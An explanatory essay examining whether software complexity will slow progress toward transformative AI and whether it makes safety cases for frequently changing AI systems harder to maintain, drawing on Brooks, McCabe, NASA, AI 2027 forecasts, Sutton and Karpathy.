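# Does software complexity slow progress toward transformative AI or make safety assurance harder?

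## What software complexity is, and the two arguments about AI

Software complexity means how many parts a program has and how much those parts depend on one another. The more complex a program is, the harder it is to understand and change. Large programs have often been expensive, late and prone to hidden faults, and two arguments apply this history to artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that complexity will slow progress in AI capabilities and so delay transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The second is that complexity makes AI systems harder to assure. Assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system is safe, which is a separate job from making it safe.

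Either argument could be right while the other is wrong, because a field can advance quickly while its products become harder to vouch for. Something like this happened with spacecraft. In a study of its own flight software, NASA (2009) noted that advances since 1968 had made it possible to build software systems a thousand times larger, while software's share of total budgets stayed small. NASA's engineers also estimated that an exceptionally good development process gets faults down to one per 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, a program of a million lines launches with about 100 faults, some of which show up during the mission, and a larger program launches with more. The reverse could also happen, since a field that slowed down would give assessors time to catch up.

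The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI capabilities improved over the previous year. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

### Measuring complexity

The standards bodies ISO and IEC define complexity as difficulty in understanding something because it has many components or relationships. The definition appears in *Complexity (glossary)* (2025), an entry in SEBoK, an online reference for systems engineers. NASA defined complexity as how hard something is to understand or verify. Neither definition gives a number, so engineers count things they hope will approximate complexity.

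Take a small program that prices a parcel. It asks 25 yes-or-no questions in a row, and each takes two lines, a test and an adjustment to the price:

```
if weight > 2:
    price = price + tariff("heavy")
if insured:
    price = price + tariff("insured")
```

The simplest measure is the number of lines, here 50. It is easy to collect and gives a fair idea of scale, but 50 lines of arithmetic with no questions would get the same count. *A Complexity Measure* (McCabe, 1976) used a program of this shape to argue against the then-common practice of limiting modules by length. Each question doubles the number of possible routes through the code, so 25 questions give 2^25 routes, about 33.5 million. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take more than nine hours. Adding ten more questions, in only 20 more lines, would increase that to over a year.

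McCabe proposed counting branching paths instead. His measure, cyclomatic complexity, treats a program as a diagram in which blocks of code are points and the possible jumps between them are arrows. The score is

v = e − n + 2p

where e is the number of arrows, n the number of points and p the number of separate diagrams, which is 1 for a single function. An IF with two branches that meet again has four points and four arrows, so it scores 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. For a single function the sum reduces to the number of decisions plus one, and the parcel program scores 26. McCabe advised programmers to stay at or below 10, a limit he called reasonable "but not magical". NASA's *SWE-220*, a rule for safety-critical software, sets the ceiling at 15 and requires a review and a stated reason for any component above it.

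The score of 26 is the size of the largest set of routes in which no route is a combination of the others. A tester could cover such a set with one parcel for which every answer is "no" and 25 parcels that each have a "yes" to a different question. All 26 tests could pass while the program overcharges every parcel that is both heavy and insured, since no test combines the two. McCabe also showed that adding statements without decisions does not change the score, however intricate the arithmetic, and that a collection of functions scores only the sum of its parts. If a programmer splits the parcel program into five functions of five questions each, every function scores only 6, but the whole program still has 33.5 million routes. The University of Auckland's *The 'Linearly Independent Paths' Metric for Java* argues that the score does not measure complexity at all and proposes renaming it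 after what it counts.

A dependency count, which is the number of other modules that a given module uses or that use it, captures some of what happens between functions. The parcel program calls one outside module, the tariff table, so its count is 1. But suppose the tariff table reads a file that the accounts department's software rewrites every night. Neither program calls the other, so a count of calls shows no link between them, yet a change to the file's format will still misprice every parcel. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), an essay that still frames much of this debate, explains that no single count is enough because a program contains several overlapping networks, including the flow of control, the flow of data and the order of events in time.

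Code measures also can't capture how well a person knows the system. Sommerville argues in *What is Complexity* that complexity depends partly on the observer, because someone who doesn't know a system's parts cannot predict what a change will do, even when the system itself is orderly. A new hire can't follow the same 50 lines that the clerk who wrote the tariff finds simple. This matters when a developer replaces staff quickly or when nobody on the staff wrote the code.

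### Where the difficulty comes from

Brooks divided the difficulty of software into essential and accidental complexity. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself. If the postal service has 25 pricing rules, any correct program must contain all 25. Accidental complexity comes from tools and past choices, such as having to write those rules in the raw instructions of a particular machine. NASA made nearly the same distinction but put more of the blame on engineers' decisions about architecture and design, and aimed most of its recommendations at those decisions. In practice, telling the two kinds apart takes judgement. A rule that looks essential to the programmer may exist only because someone earlier wrote an unnecessary requirement, and NASA found that such requirements regularly caused trouble.

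Technical debt is the part of accidental complexity that a team takes on to save time. A programmer in a hurry might type the insurance surcharge into twelve places instead of one, and whoever changes the surcharge later has to find all twelve.

Unlike the parcel program, a learned system gets its behaviour mainly from parameters, which are numbers that a training process fits to data, and much less from rules that programmers wrote. Anyone can point to the line in the parcel program that charges extra for weight, but a learned system that priced parcels might have no such line. Its owners would find out how it treats heavy parcels largely by testing it on some.

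An agent scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A language model on its own produces text, but a scaffold lets it edit files and run commands. In *Harness Engineering*, a source-code study of eleven coding agents, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) prefer "harness" for the finished product and "scaffold" for its structural code, but acknowledge that most people use the two words almost interchangeably.

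A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe it as a claim (such as that the model cannot help with a certain kind of attack), evidence (such as test results) and an argument that connects them. Developers start with a broad claim and break it into smaller, testable ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this for the claim that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold.

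### Three layers of an AI product

An AI product has at least three layers, and evidence about one may be of little use in understanding the others. Much confusion in this debate comes from treating the product as one piece of software.

The first is the code that trains the model, whose core can be very short. In *microgpt* (February 2026), Karpathy presented a single 200-line Python file that trains and runs a small GPT-type language model, and wrote that "everything else is just efficiency". That is true of the algorithm, but it understates the engineering. For a frontier developer, efficiency includes spreading one training run over thousands of chips and recovering when some of them fail, and people have to write and maintain the code that does this. The short file therefore doesn't show that building a frontier model takes little software.

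The learned parameters are the second layer. Julio points out in *Demystifying AI* that Karpathy's model has 4,192 of them, while models on the scale of ChatGPT have hundreds of billions, which is tens of millions of times more. Whether these parameters count as "complexity" in the software engineer's sense is an open question. They depend on one another and are hard to understand, but no programmer has to write or edit them one at a time, so having more of them need not mean more labour.

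The third layer is the scaffold, together with the serving software that runs the model for its users. This layer is ordinary written code, and its size varies widely. Barbaste and colleagues found that the scaffold of Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent, has about 100 lines, while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million. According to *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, press analyses of an accidental disclosure in March 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Code at roughly 512,000 lines in almost 2,000 files. Barbaste and colleagues warn that line counts do not compare well across programming languages, and they use them only for orders of magnitude.

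Decades of research on software faults, effort and overruns is about code that people wrote. The findings apply fairly directly to the scaffold, the serving software and the training code, but only by analogy to the parameters. For safety, the layers are harder to separate because the scaffold contains many of the controls, such as rules for which commands an agent may run, when it must ask a person, and what it can access. The same parameters in a different scaffold make a different system, so an assessor has to judge the two together.

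### The progress argument

Set out as premises, the argument that complexity slows AI runs as follows.

1. Advances in AI need ever larger software.
2. The cost of each further piece of work rises as software grows.
3. Nothing offsets that rise.

If all three hold, each step toward transformative AI costs more than the one before, and progress slows.

The first premise depends heavily on the layer. If capability comes mostly from more parameters, data and computing power, the written code may grow only modestly while the model improves a great deal. Mini-SWE-Agent is suggestive evidence of this, because its scores on a standard coding test fall in the same range as those of systems with a thousand times as much code. The developers reported those scores themselves, using different models, so the comparison is loose. Barbaste and colleagues attribute most of the extra code in the big products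 to things such as safety, user experience and extensions, which a commercial product needs but which do not raise benchmark scores.

The second premise is about how fast effort grows with program size. Engineers often write this as Effort = a × Size^b, where b is the effort exponent. If b is 1, a program ten times larger takes ten times the work. If b is 1.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, it takes about 16 times as much. Brooks gave the reason to expect b to be above 1: the parts of a program interact, so the complexity of the whole grows "much more than linearly" with size. But b still has to be measured, because a small difference in its value makes a large difference to the argument.

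The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the easiest to refute, because one large enough offset would make it false. That offset could be better tools, reuse of existing code, AI that writes code, or budgets that grow faster than costs. The best-known reason to doubt that better tools would be enough is Brooks's forecast that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade. But the thousandfold growth that NASA described happened without software consuming the budget. NASA's engineers did not see this as a reason to relax, because ambitions had grown along with methods.

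### The assurance argument

The argument about safety has a different structure.

1. Evidence that a system is safe holds for the version that developers tested.
2. AI systems change often.
3. Rechecking a system after each change costs more than developers spend on it.

If these hold, people will regularly be using a system whose safety case describes an earlier version. The system might still be safe, but the safety case would no longer justify saying so.

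The first premise could mean that a change voids only the claims that depend on the changed part. It could also mean that any change voids all the evidence, but that is surely too strong, since nobody retests an aircraft's brakes because the airline changed a reading light. On the looser reading, complexity matters because it affects how many claims a change voids. In the parcel program, raising one surcharge affects one question, while changing how the program rounds prices affects every route through it. With a learned model, assessors often can't tell beforehand which claims further training will affect, so a cautious assessor has to treat most of them as open.

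Both old and new observations support the second premise. Brooks wrote that all successful software gets changed, and under Lehman's laws of software evolution, a program must keep changing to stay useful. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight coding agents from April and July 2026 and had to substantially revise three of their own earlier observations. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products rely on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so an organisation can freeze its own code and still end up running a version of the model it never assessed.

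The third premise depends on how much developers spend as well as on the software itself. More interdependence makes rechecking more expensive, but a developer could decide to spend more, or could automate enough of the testing to lower the cost. AI coding agents complicate both arguments. They make code cheaper to write, which weakens the progress argument's claim that nothing offsets rising costs. But cheaper code also lets developers change their products more often, which increases the amount of rechecking needed.

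## The view that complexity slows AI progress

The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that by about 2045 machines would surpass human intelligence and set off runaway progress, which he calls the singularity. His forecast relied on the exponential growth of computing power. In *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, an October 2011 essay in *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves replied that running existing software faster would not be enough. Someone would also have to write far smarter software, and they thought nobody could do that without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition" (Allen and Greaves, 2011).

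Allen and Greaves expected understanding of the brain to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. They argued that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further advance is harder. They saw the brain as an extreme case. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors, but evolution has refined each structure in the brain separately, so what a scientist learns about one circuit may not carry over to the next. The economist Arnold Kling quotes this comparison at length in *The Complexity Brake* and thinks the same brake operates in cancer research and macroeconomics.

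The complexity brake is a claim about the science of cognition, and it differs from the claim that large programs cost more to extend. Neuroscience could stall while AI software stayed small and cheap. To get from slow neuroscience to slow AI, Allen and Greaves needed a further premise, that the software depends on the neuroscience. An outline of their argument, AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, lists two other routes to the software, which are copying a brain and building something equivalent from scratch. The field has mostly taken the last of these. The algorithm in Karpathy's short language-model program, for example, contains no theory of cognition. So the premise has aged badly, even if the authors were right about neuroscience. (Kurzweil's own reply, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), came within days and complained that the essay ignored the arguments in his book.)

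The writer Ramez Naam's version of the argument does not depend on brain science. He argued that designing minds is a problem of "non-linear complexity", so a mind twice as intelligent is more than twice as hard to create. In a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes, difficulty grows with the square of intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since the square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70% of 2.

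That arithmetic is inconsistent with the example's starting point, because the same rule would let a team of intelligence 1 design only a mind of intelligence 1, yet the example begins with the team having built a 2. If the rule is rescaled so that the team can build a 2 in some fixed period, the AI can build a 2.8 in the next period, its successor can build a 3.4, and the series levels off at 4. This supports a weaker version of Naam's conclusion, in which AI improves in shrinking steps toward a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the assumption that each generation gets the same time and computing power as the one before.

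### Brooks's limit on better tools

Brooks's 1986 essay sets a limit that has nothing to do with brains. The time a task takes is the sum of the times its parts take, so a tool that speeds up some parts leaves the others as they were. If tools can speed up a share f of the work by a factor s, the speedup of the whole is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a programmer making a change spends five days working out what the program should do and five days writing the code and fixing slips, so f is one half. A tool that makes the coding and fixing ten times faster cuts the job from ten days to five and a half, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even if a tool made that part instantaneous, the five days of thinking would remain, so no tool of this kind can more than double the programmer's productivity.

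| Share f that tools can speed up | Speedup if s = 10 | Speedup if s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The value of f therefore matters much more than the power of the tool. Brooks believed that the essential part, which is specifying, designing and testing the ideas in a program, already took most of the time. In a 1995 follow-up he put the accidental part at "about half or less" of the work, but he called this an opinion and said that measurement could in principle settle the question.

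A ceiling on productivity doesn't by itself imply a slowdown. If f is one half, better tools can still offset a doubling of costs, but no more than that. Brooks's limit therefore supports only the third premise of the progress argument, that nothing offsets the rise in costs, and doesn't show that costs rise.

### Luu's objection

The most detailed attack on Brooks's estimate is *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), by the programmer Dan Luu. Luu argued that nobody can put a bound on f without foreseeing every future tool and every problem that people don't yet attempt because their tools make it hopeless.

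Much of Luu's evidence is historical. Brooks thought that programming languages had delivered most of what they could, shortly before scripting languages and automatic memory management became widespread. He also doubted that faster computers would help programmers much, but about a decade later Microsoft's Windows 2000 team struggled with slow machines and primitive tools for combining its work. The team had about 5,000 people and 30 million lines of code, and it could merge 100 changes on a good day and none on a bad one. In 1995 Brooks wondered whether building a large system every day was too much work, but Google and others soon built tools that let their engineers do it continuously.

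Luu also describes a problem that nobody in 1986 would have considered. An ordinary data query at Luu's workplace used about a year of processor time and finished in minutes. Luu estimates that the same query would have needed ten Cray-2 supercomputers, and by one count only 27 Cray-2s were ever made. Luu puts the essential share of such work at under 1%.

This is a good argument against treating f as fixed at one half. Brooks judged f by the tools and problems he knew, and several of his specific judgements were wrong within ten years. His remarks are also hard to reconcile with each other. He wrote in 1995 that a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical", but if only half the work is accidental, removing all of it would give only a twofold gain, however long that took.

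The objection is weaker as evidence that tools have made complexity easy to handle. Luu's speedups are one experienced programmer's guesses, not measurements, and many concern tasks that nobody was doing in 1986. When tools improved, companies took on bigger projects, as NASA's engineers did with spacecraft, so large projects could remain slow and expensive even if each task became much faster. Luu also doesn't refute Brooks's best-known claim, that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade. Luu dismisses it as meaningless because nobody can say what counts as a single development.

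The formula still holds for any value of f, but the tools have changed. Brooks was writing about tools that leave the thinking to people, while an AI system that helps with specification and design does work he thought tools could not reach. If such systems can do that work well, f could approach 1 and the ceiling would rise steeply. If they handle only the work that is easy to check, the remaining work will limit the gain, as Brooks said.

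### What people now think the bottleneck is

*Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a 2026 post by a programmer with almost 15 years' experience, argues that some software work remains hard to automate. The programmer accepts that coding agents outperform almost all humans at a great many coding activities, but asks why agents seem so impressive in personal use and yet have changed so little in most large organisations.

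Part of the answer is unwritten knowledge. The post gives the example of a module that experienced staff know to leave alone because three attempts to change it failed spectacularly. An agent reading the code sees nothing unusual, and it would be useless if it asked about everything, so it has to guess. Its guesses often produce a patch that works for the case at hand but makes the program harder to change later. Since each developer now runs several agents, this technical debt builds up faster.

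The other part is coordination. The post compares a software team to two people carrying a heavy object downstairs, who must go slowly to stay in step. Faster coding does not by itself speed up code review, product decisions, legal checks or customers' reactions. These are the 1 − f in Brooks's formula. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* makes a similar point from two software projects its author helped lead, one taking about one person-year and the other roughly 100. It disputes the idea that an AI able to carry out month-long tasks would be ready for projects of any size.

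These observations come from practice and mostly concern companies that sell software. An AI developer has the same trouble with unwritten knowledge and coordination, but it can learn whether a new training method works from its own experiments, without waiting for the market to respond. The coordination argument therefore probably applies only partly to AI research.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use the first kind of task, where progress has been fast. When they and their collaborators had frontier agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

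Complexity is one reason such a gap might exist. As with the parcel program, passing the available tests does not prove that the whole program is correct, and it is weaker evidence as a project grows, so developers have to rely more on judgement. But Kapoor and colleagues do not base their argument on complexity, and they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They predict delays at a later stage, when people and organisations have to change before AI can change society. In medicine, for instance, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still took years. Such delays could hold back transformative AI even if capabilities kept improving quickly.

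### The allowance for large codebases in AI 2027

Few people have quantified how long complexity will delay AI progress. One attempt is in the forecasts behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with the forecasting company FutureSearch to estimate when an AI developer would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do all the coding in AI research much faster and more cheaply than the developer's best engineer.

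One of their two methods started from the date when AI would roughly match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that people worked on for up to eight hours in the comparison runs. It then added time for each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. RE-Bench tasks typically involve changing about 250 lines in files that total 500. To close the first gap, the AI would have to handle month-long projects that change up to 10,000 lines in files totalling 20,000. The next gap was "engineering complexity", for which it would have to change more than 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000.

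Lifland's estimate for this gap shows how much judgement goes into such a figure.

1. The number of lines changed doubles and the surrounding code grows 25-fold. Lifland guessed that the first matters more, and treated the two together as a fourfold increase in size.
2. A fourfold increase is two doublings. At about three months of AI progress per doubling, that makes six months.
3. Lifland halved this to three months, because in past data the tasks had been getting harder in other ways at the same time.
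4. The range came from dividing and multiplying by six, which gives half a month to 18 months.

Jurkovic adopted the same figures, while FutureSearch's forecasters estimated 11 months. The forecasters thought the AI might need to understand a million lines, and they doubted that an AI able to write a new project of a given length could also find and fix bugs in an existing one. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives their reasons for thinking that an AI that had mastered 500-line tasks might still be "very far" from production work.

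Two other gaps on the list also relate at least partly to complexity. One is for projects that span several codebases, and the other is for work without ready-made tests. The figures below are months of progress at the 2024 pace, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
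| No ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Sum of the medians for all seven gaps | 42.5 | 74.6 |

Large codebases account for about 7% of Lifland's total and 15% of FutureSearch's. Including the other two gaps raises the shares to about 25% and 40%. So even the more sceptical forecasters treated complexity as a delay of months or a few years.

A critic in the discussion of *Comments on AI 2027* objected that this way of forecasting has a poor record, because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. Someone replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal. The forecast does allow for unknown gaps, adding 5.5 months in Lifland's estimate and 14.7 in FutureSearch's, though any such allowance is necessarily a guess.

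Later revisions moved the forecast dates considerably, for reasons unrelated to codebase complexity. In May 2025 Lifland moved this method's median from December 2028 to March 2030, mainly by modelling diminishing returns to research better, and left the allowance for engineering complexity unchanged. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug in the simulation's code that had shifted the median by about nine months, three times that allowance.

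By then the team had built a new model, and its forecasts soon moved earlier again. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the team's forecasters, moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, relied on three indicators: the length of tasks AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up their engineers. None of these accounts separately for complex codebases, but the third includes their effect, because the engineers work in large codebases and any trouble the AI has there reduces the measured speedup. Measuring the effect this way is better than guessing the number of months, but it no longer shows how much of the remaining delay is due to complexity.

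### When rising complexity would slow progress

Whether any of these arguments implies slower progress depends on how the extra resources that complexity requires compare with the resources available. Let C be the resources needed for the next step in AI capability, and R the resources applied in a year, counting people, computing power and AI that does people's work. Progress then runs at R/C steps a year. Complexity raises C, but the pace falls only if C grows faster than R.

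Suppose, pessimistically, that every step requires a developer's software to double in size, and that the effort exponent b is 1.2, the illustrative figure used earlier. Each step then takes 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as much effort as the one before. To keep taking one step a year, the developer has to multiply its resources by 2.3 annually. If b were 1, it would still have to double them because there would be more software to write. Complexity therefore adds the difference between 2 and 2.3, or about 15% a year. A higher measured exponent would make this addition larger.

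Such burdens look small when resources grow exponentially. If b is 1, a codebase 25 times larger takes 25 times the effort, and if b is 1.2, it takes about 48 times. A developer whose effective resources double every three months would have 25 times as much in 14 months and 48 times as much in 17. Lifland used much the same reasoning to infer a short delay from a large increase in code. The reasoning would fail if the doubling stopped, or if the AI could not complete some projects however much of its labour the developer applied.

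Brooks's formula shows one way the doubling could stop. If AI does half of the research work and gets ever faster at it, total output levels off at twice its old value until AI takes over some of the other half. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* sets a similar condition, accepting that the problems will not matter much if agents' capabilities "grow faster than the problems accumulate", for instance if agents become able to rewrite a debt-ridden program overnight.

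The most recent evidence suggests that resources are outweighing the effects of complexity. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone has sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. They now think an AI better than any team of human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

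The estimate covers one company and has a wide range, but even its low end is faster than the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues also stress that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires raising employees' productivity by much more than that, because progress also depends on computing power. If they are right, the productivity gain has probably already exceeded the twofold limit implied by Brooks's estimate.

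Complexity may still be delaying transformative AI even if progress never slows down, because R/C can rise while complexity keeps it from rising as fast as it otherwise would. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare how much AI speeds up work on small, new programs with how much it speeds up work on large, old ones.

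## The view that AI progress avoids the complexity limit

People who think complexity will do little to slow AI give three different reasons. One is that developers can build an intelligent system without understanding how intelligence works. Another is that training replaces most of the rules programmers would otherwise have to write. The last is that computing power and AI labour will be enough to handle whatever complexity remains. The argument that complexity slows progress depends on all of its premises, so it fails if any one of these replies is right.

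### Building intelligence without understanding it

Allen and Greaves held that people must understand cognition before they can build intelligent software. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, disagreed. People can scan and simulate things they don't understand, much as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. In Cannon's view, a detailed enough simulation of a brain would think even if nobody could explain how. This assumes that thinking depends on the pattern of activity in a brain rather than on what the brain is made of.

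Allen and Greaves had objected that a scan would have to capture how the brain works over time as well as its structure. Cannon agreed, but saw no reason why scanners would not improve at both, and gave functional MRI as an example. Cannon's claim is therefore that scanning will keep improving exponentially until it captures everything that matters. Functional MRI is a weak example, because it tracks blood flow in small volumes that each contain many thousands of neurons. A copied brain would also think only about as well as the original, and improving it might still require understanding it.

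Kurzweil did not go as far as Cannon. In a reply largely reprinted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he said that researchers do need to understand in detail how each type of neuron works, but that there is much less to understand than Allen and Greaves supposed. If every circuit in the brain were unique, he argued, the brain's design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the design comes from the genome, which supplies only tens of millions of bytes for about 100 trillion connections. If the figure is 50 million, that is one byte for every two million connections. Kurzweil concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns, and that much of the remaining information comes from experience, which AI systems can also learn from.

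This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit is unique, but it limits only the length of the design. A short design can still be hard to find or understand, as with the parcel program and its millions of routes. The blog post also warns against judging the complexity of the cerebrum by that of the cerebellum, which Kurzweil had cited for its repetition.

Kurzweil's argument contradicts the first premise of the progress argument, that advances need ever larger software, because a short design could grow into a very complicated mind. Cannon's argument applies more to the second premise, that each further piece of work takes more effort as software grows, because someone who can simply copy a system doesn't have to work out how its parts interact.

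Kurzweil also remarked that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar tasks. This observation has turned out to matter more than his figures about the genome.

### Learning in place of written rules

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). He argued that researchers like to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs.

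The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what good players know. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Early vision programs looked for edges and other shapes that their designers thought important. Modern networks learn what to look for, and their designers build in only a few general assumptions about images.

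Sutton argues that building knowledge into a method tends to complicate it in ways that make it less able to use extra computing power. He also argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so developers should write only the methods that can discover this complexity. A system built this way may be as complex as any other, but most of its complexity is in its parameters rather than in written code.

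*Software 2.0*, a 2017 essay by Karpathy, describes the same change as a new kind of programming. The programmer states a goal, writes a rough skeleton of the program and uses training to find parameters that meet the goal. The dataset then determines much of the behavior that source code would otherwise specify. To price parcels this way, a team would collect thousands of examples of correctly priced parcels and train a network on them. If the network overcharged parcels that were both heavy and insured, the team would add more examples of such parcels instead of looking for a faulty line of code.

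Karpathy argued that such systems are also easier to change. A typical network mostly repeats two operations, multiplying tables of numbers and replacing negative results with zero, so programmers have to implement only a few operations well. Every run takes the same amount of calculation, without the varying routes through the code that McCabe worried about. A team can double a network's speed by removing half the channels in its layers and retraining it, though it will lose some quality. Doubling the speed of a large conventional program could take a lot of engineering. If two networks have to work together, the team can train them as one, and each will adjust to the other.

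Both essays deny the first premise on the grounds that capability comes mainly from computation and data, while the hand-written part of the system stays small. Karpathy's essay also assumes that, for many tasks, collecting examples of the right behaviour is easier than writing the rules. If enlarging a network is as simple as adding channels and retraining, the second premise also fails, at least for the learned part.

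Karpathy acknowledged that developers will sometimes have to choose between a model they understand that is 90% accurate and one they don't understand that is 99% accurate. He also acknowledged that a network can fail silently, for example by picking up biases in its data. Some people still have to label and clean the data, while others maintain the training code.

### What Sutton and Karpathy have said since

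Sutton thinks large language models are only partly an example of the bitter lesson, although they seem to support it strongly. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he said that they use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, which they get from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, but so far language models have kept improving quickly.

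Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems, so he has a commercial interest in this prediction. His co-founder Khurram Javed argues in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that generating artificial training data doesn't end developers' dependence on people, because human experts still have to decide which data are good. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, considers this dependence unavoidable for language, because a model can generate more examples of what a summary looks like, but people have to keep supplying the facts in the summaries.

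This criticism does not make the first premise true, because the human knowledge enters as data and the code can stay small. But it suggests that some of the labour saved on writing rules goes into choosing and checking data instead. If that labour grew quickly enough, a version of the progress argument could still hold, with "data" in place of "software".

Sutton is still optimistic that AI will need little code. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he said it was possible to imagine a core architecture of "something like five pages of code", unlike Windows, which would fill many books. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) also reports that he admitted he can't yet show large examples of his design, because it needs a reliable way for networks to keep learning without forgetting. The five-page figure is therefore a hope for a system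 that nobody has built. He also told Patel that the lesson describes one 70-year period and need not apply to the next.

Karpathy now puts more weight on a condition from his 2017 essay, that a computer can verify success. In a November 2025 passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), he wrote that this is the best predictor of what a network can learn. The system has to be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward when it does well. Pricing parcels meets this condition easily because every parcel has a correct price, but deciding which delivery services to offer does not, because the results take months to arrive and have many causes.

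Karpathy has also described a further stage, "Software 3.0", in which people program a language model in English. Bytepawn's *Karpathy*, a summary of his 2025 talk, gives Tesla's replacement of hand-written rules with vision networks as an example of the earlier stage, and says that in the new one the prompt is the source code. People then have text to write and maintain again, though probably much less of it. By 2026 Karpathy felt that he was becoming a bottleneck in "knowing what are we trying to build", according to remarks quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. Deciding what to build is close to what Brooks called the essential part of the work, and people may still have to do it even if learning takes over most of the rule-writing.

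### Paying for complexity with computing power and AI labour

Even if AI software keeps growing and each addition takes more resources, developers may have enough. The third premise, that nothing offsets this increase, would then be false. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the fullest defence of a similar idea, but it responds to an argument about computational complexity, which is how running time grows with the size of a problem.

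A standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a number of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 trips, and twenty allow about 61 quadrillion. Gwern argues against the view that most tasks requiring intelligence are like this. On that view, a much better AI could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, gain only slightly from doing so, and change little in the world.

Gwern thinks every step of this argument is doubtful. People seldom need the perfect answer, and programs have found a trip through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Growth rates also leave out constant factors, so one machine can be thousands of times faster than another even though both slow down in the same way as problems grow. An AI can obtain more computing power or copy itself, so it would never have to accept the weaker successor in Naam's example.

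Small advantages can also add up to large ones. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that a leading program of 2016 would be expected to win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would have about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

Not all of this applies to software complexity, because how complicated a program is doesn't determine how long it takes to run. A few lines of code that try every order of visiting 30 cities would take an ordinary computer longer than the age of the universe, while a million-line payroll system might finish in minutes.

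The points about resources carry over best. In the formula Effort = *a* × Size^*b*, a faster worker lowers *a* but leaves the exponent *b* unchanged. If AI reduced *a* by 90%, the same effort would produce a program ten times larger when *b* is 1, and about seven times larger when *b* is 1.2. More computing power also makes it possible to run more AI workers, and gains can compound if those workers improve their own tools.

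Copying an AI would avoid some of the difficulty of adding people to a software project. A copy of an AI that already knows a program needs no training, whereas a new employee takes up colleagues' time. But the copies still have to coordinate once they start making different changes. Sutton described a related problem to Patel, that an AI might send a copy of itself away to learn something and then be unable to safely absorb what the copy learned.

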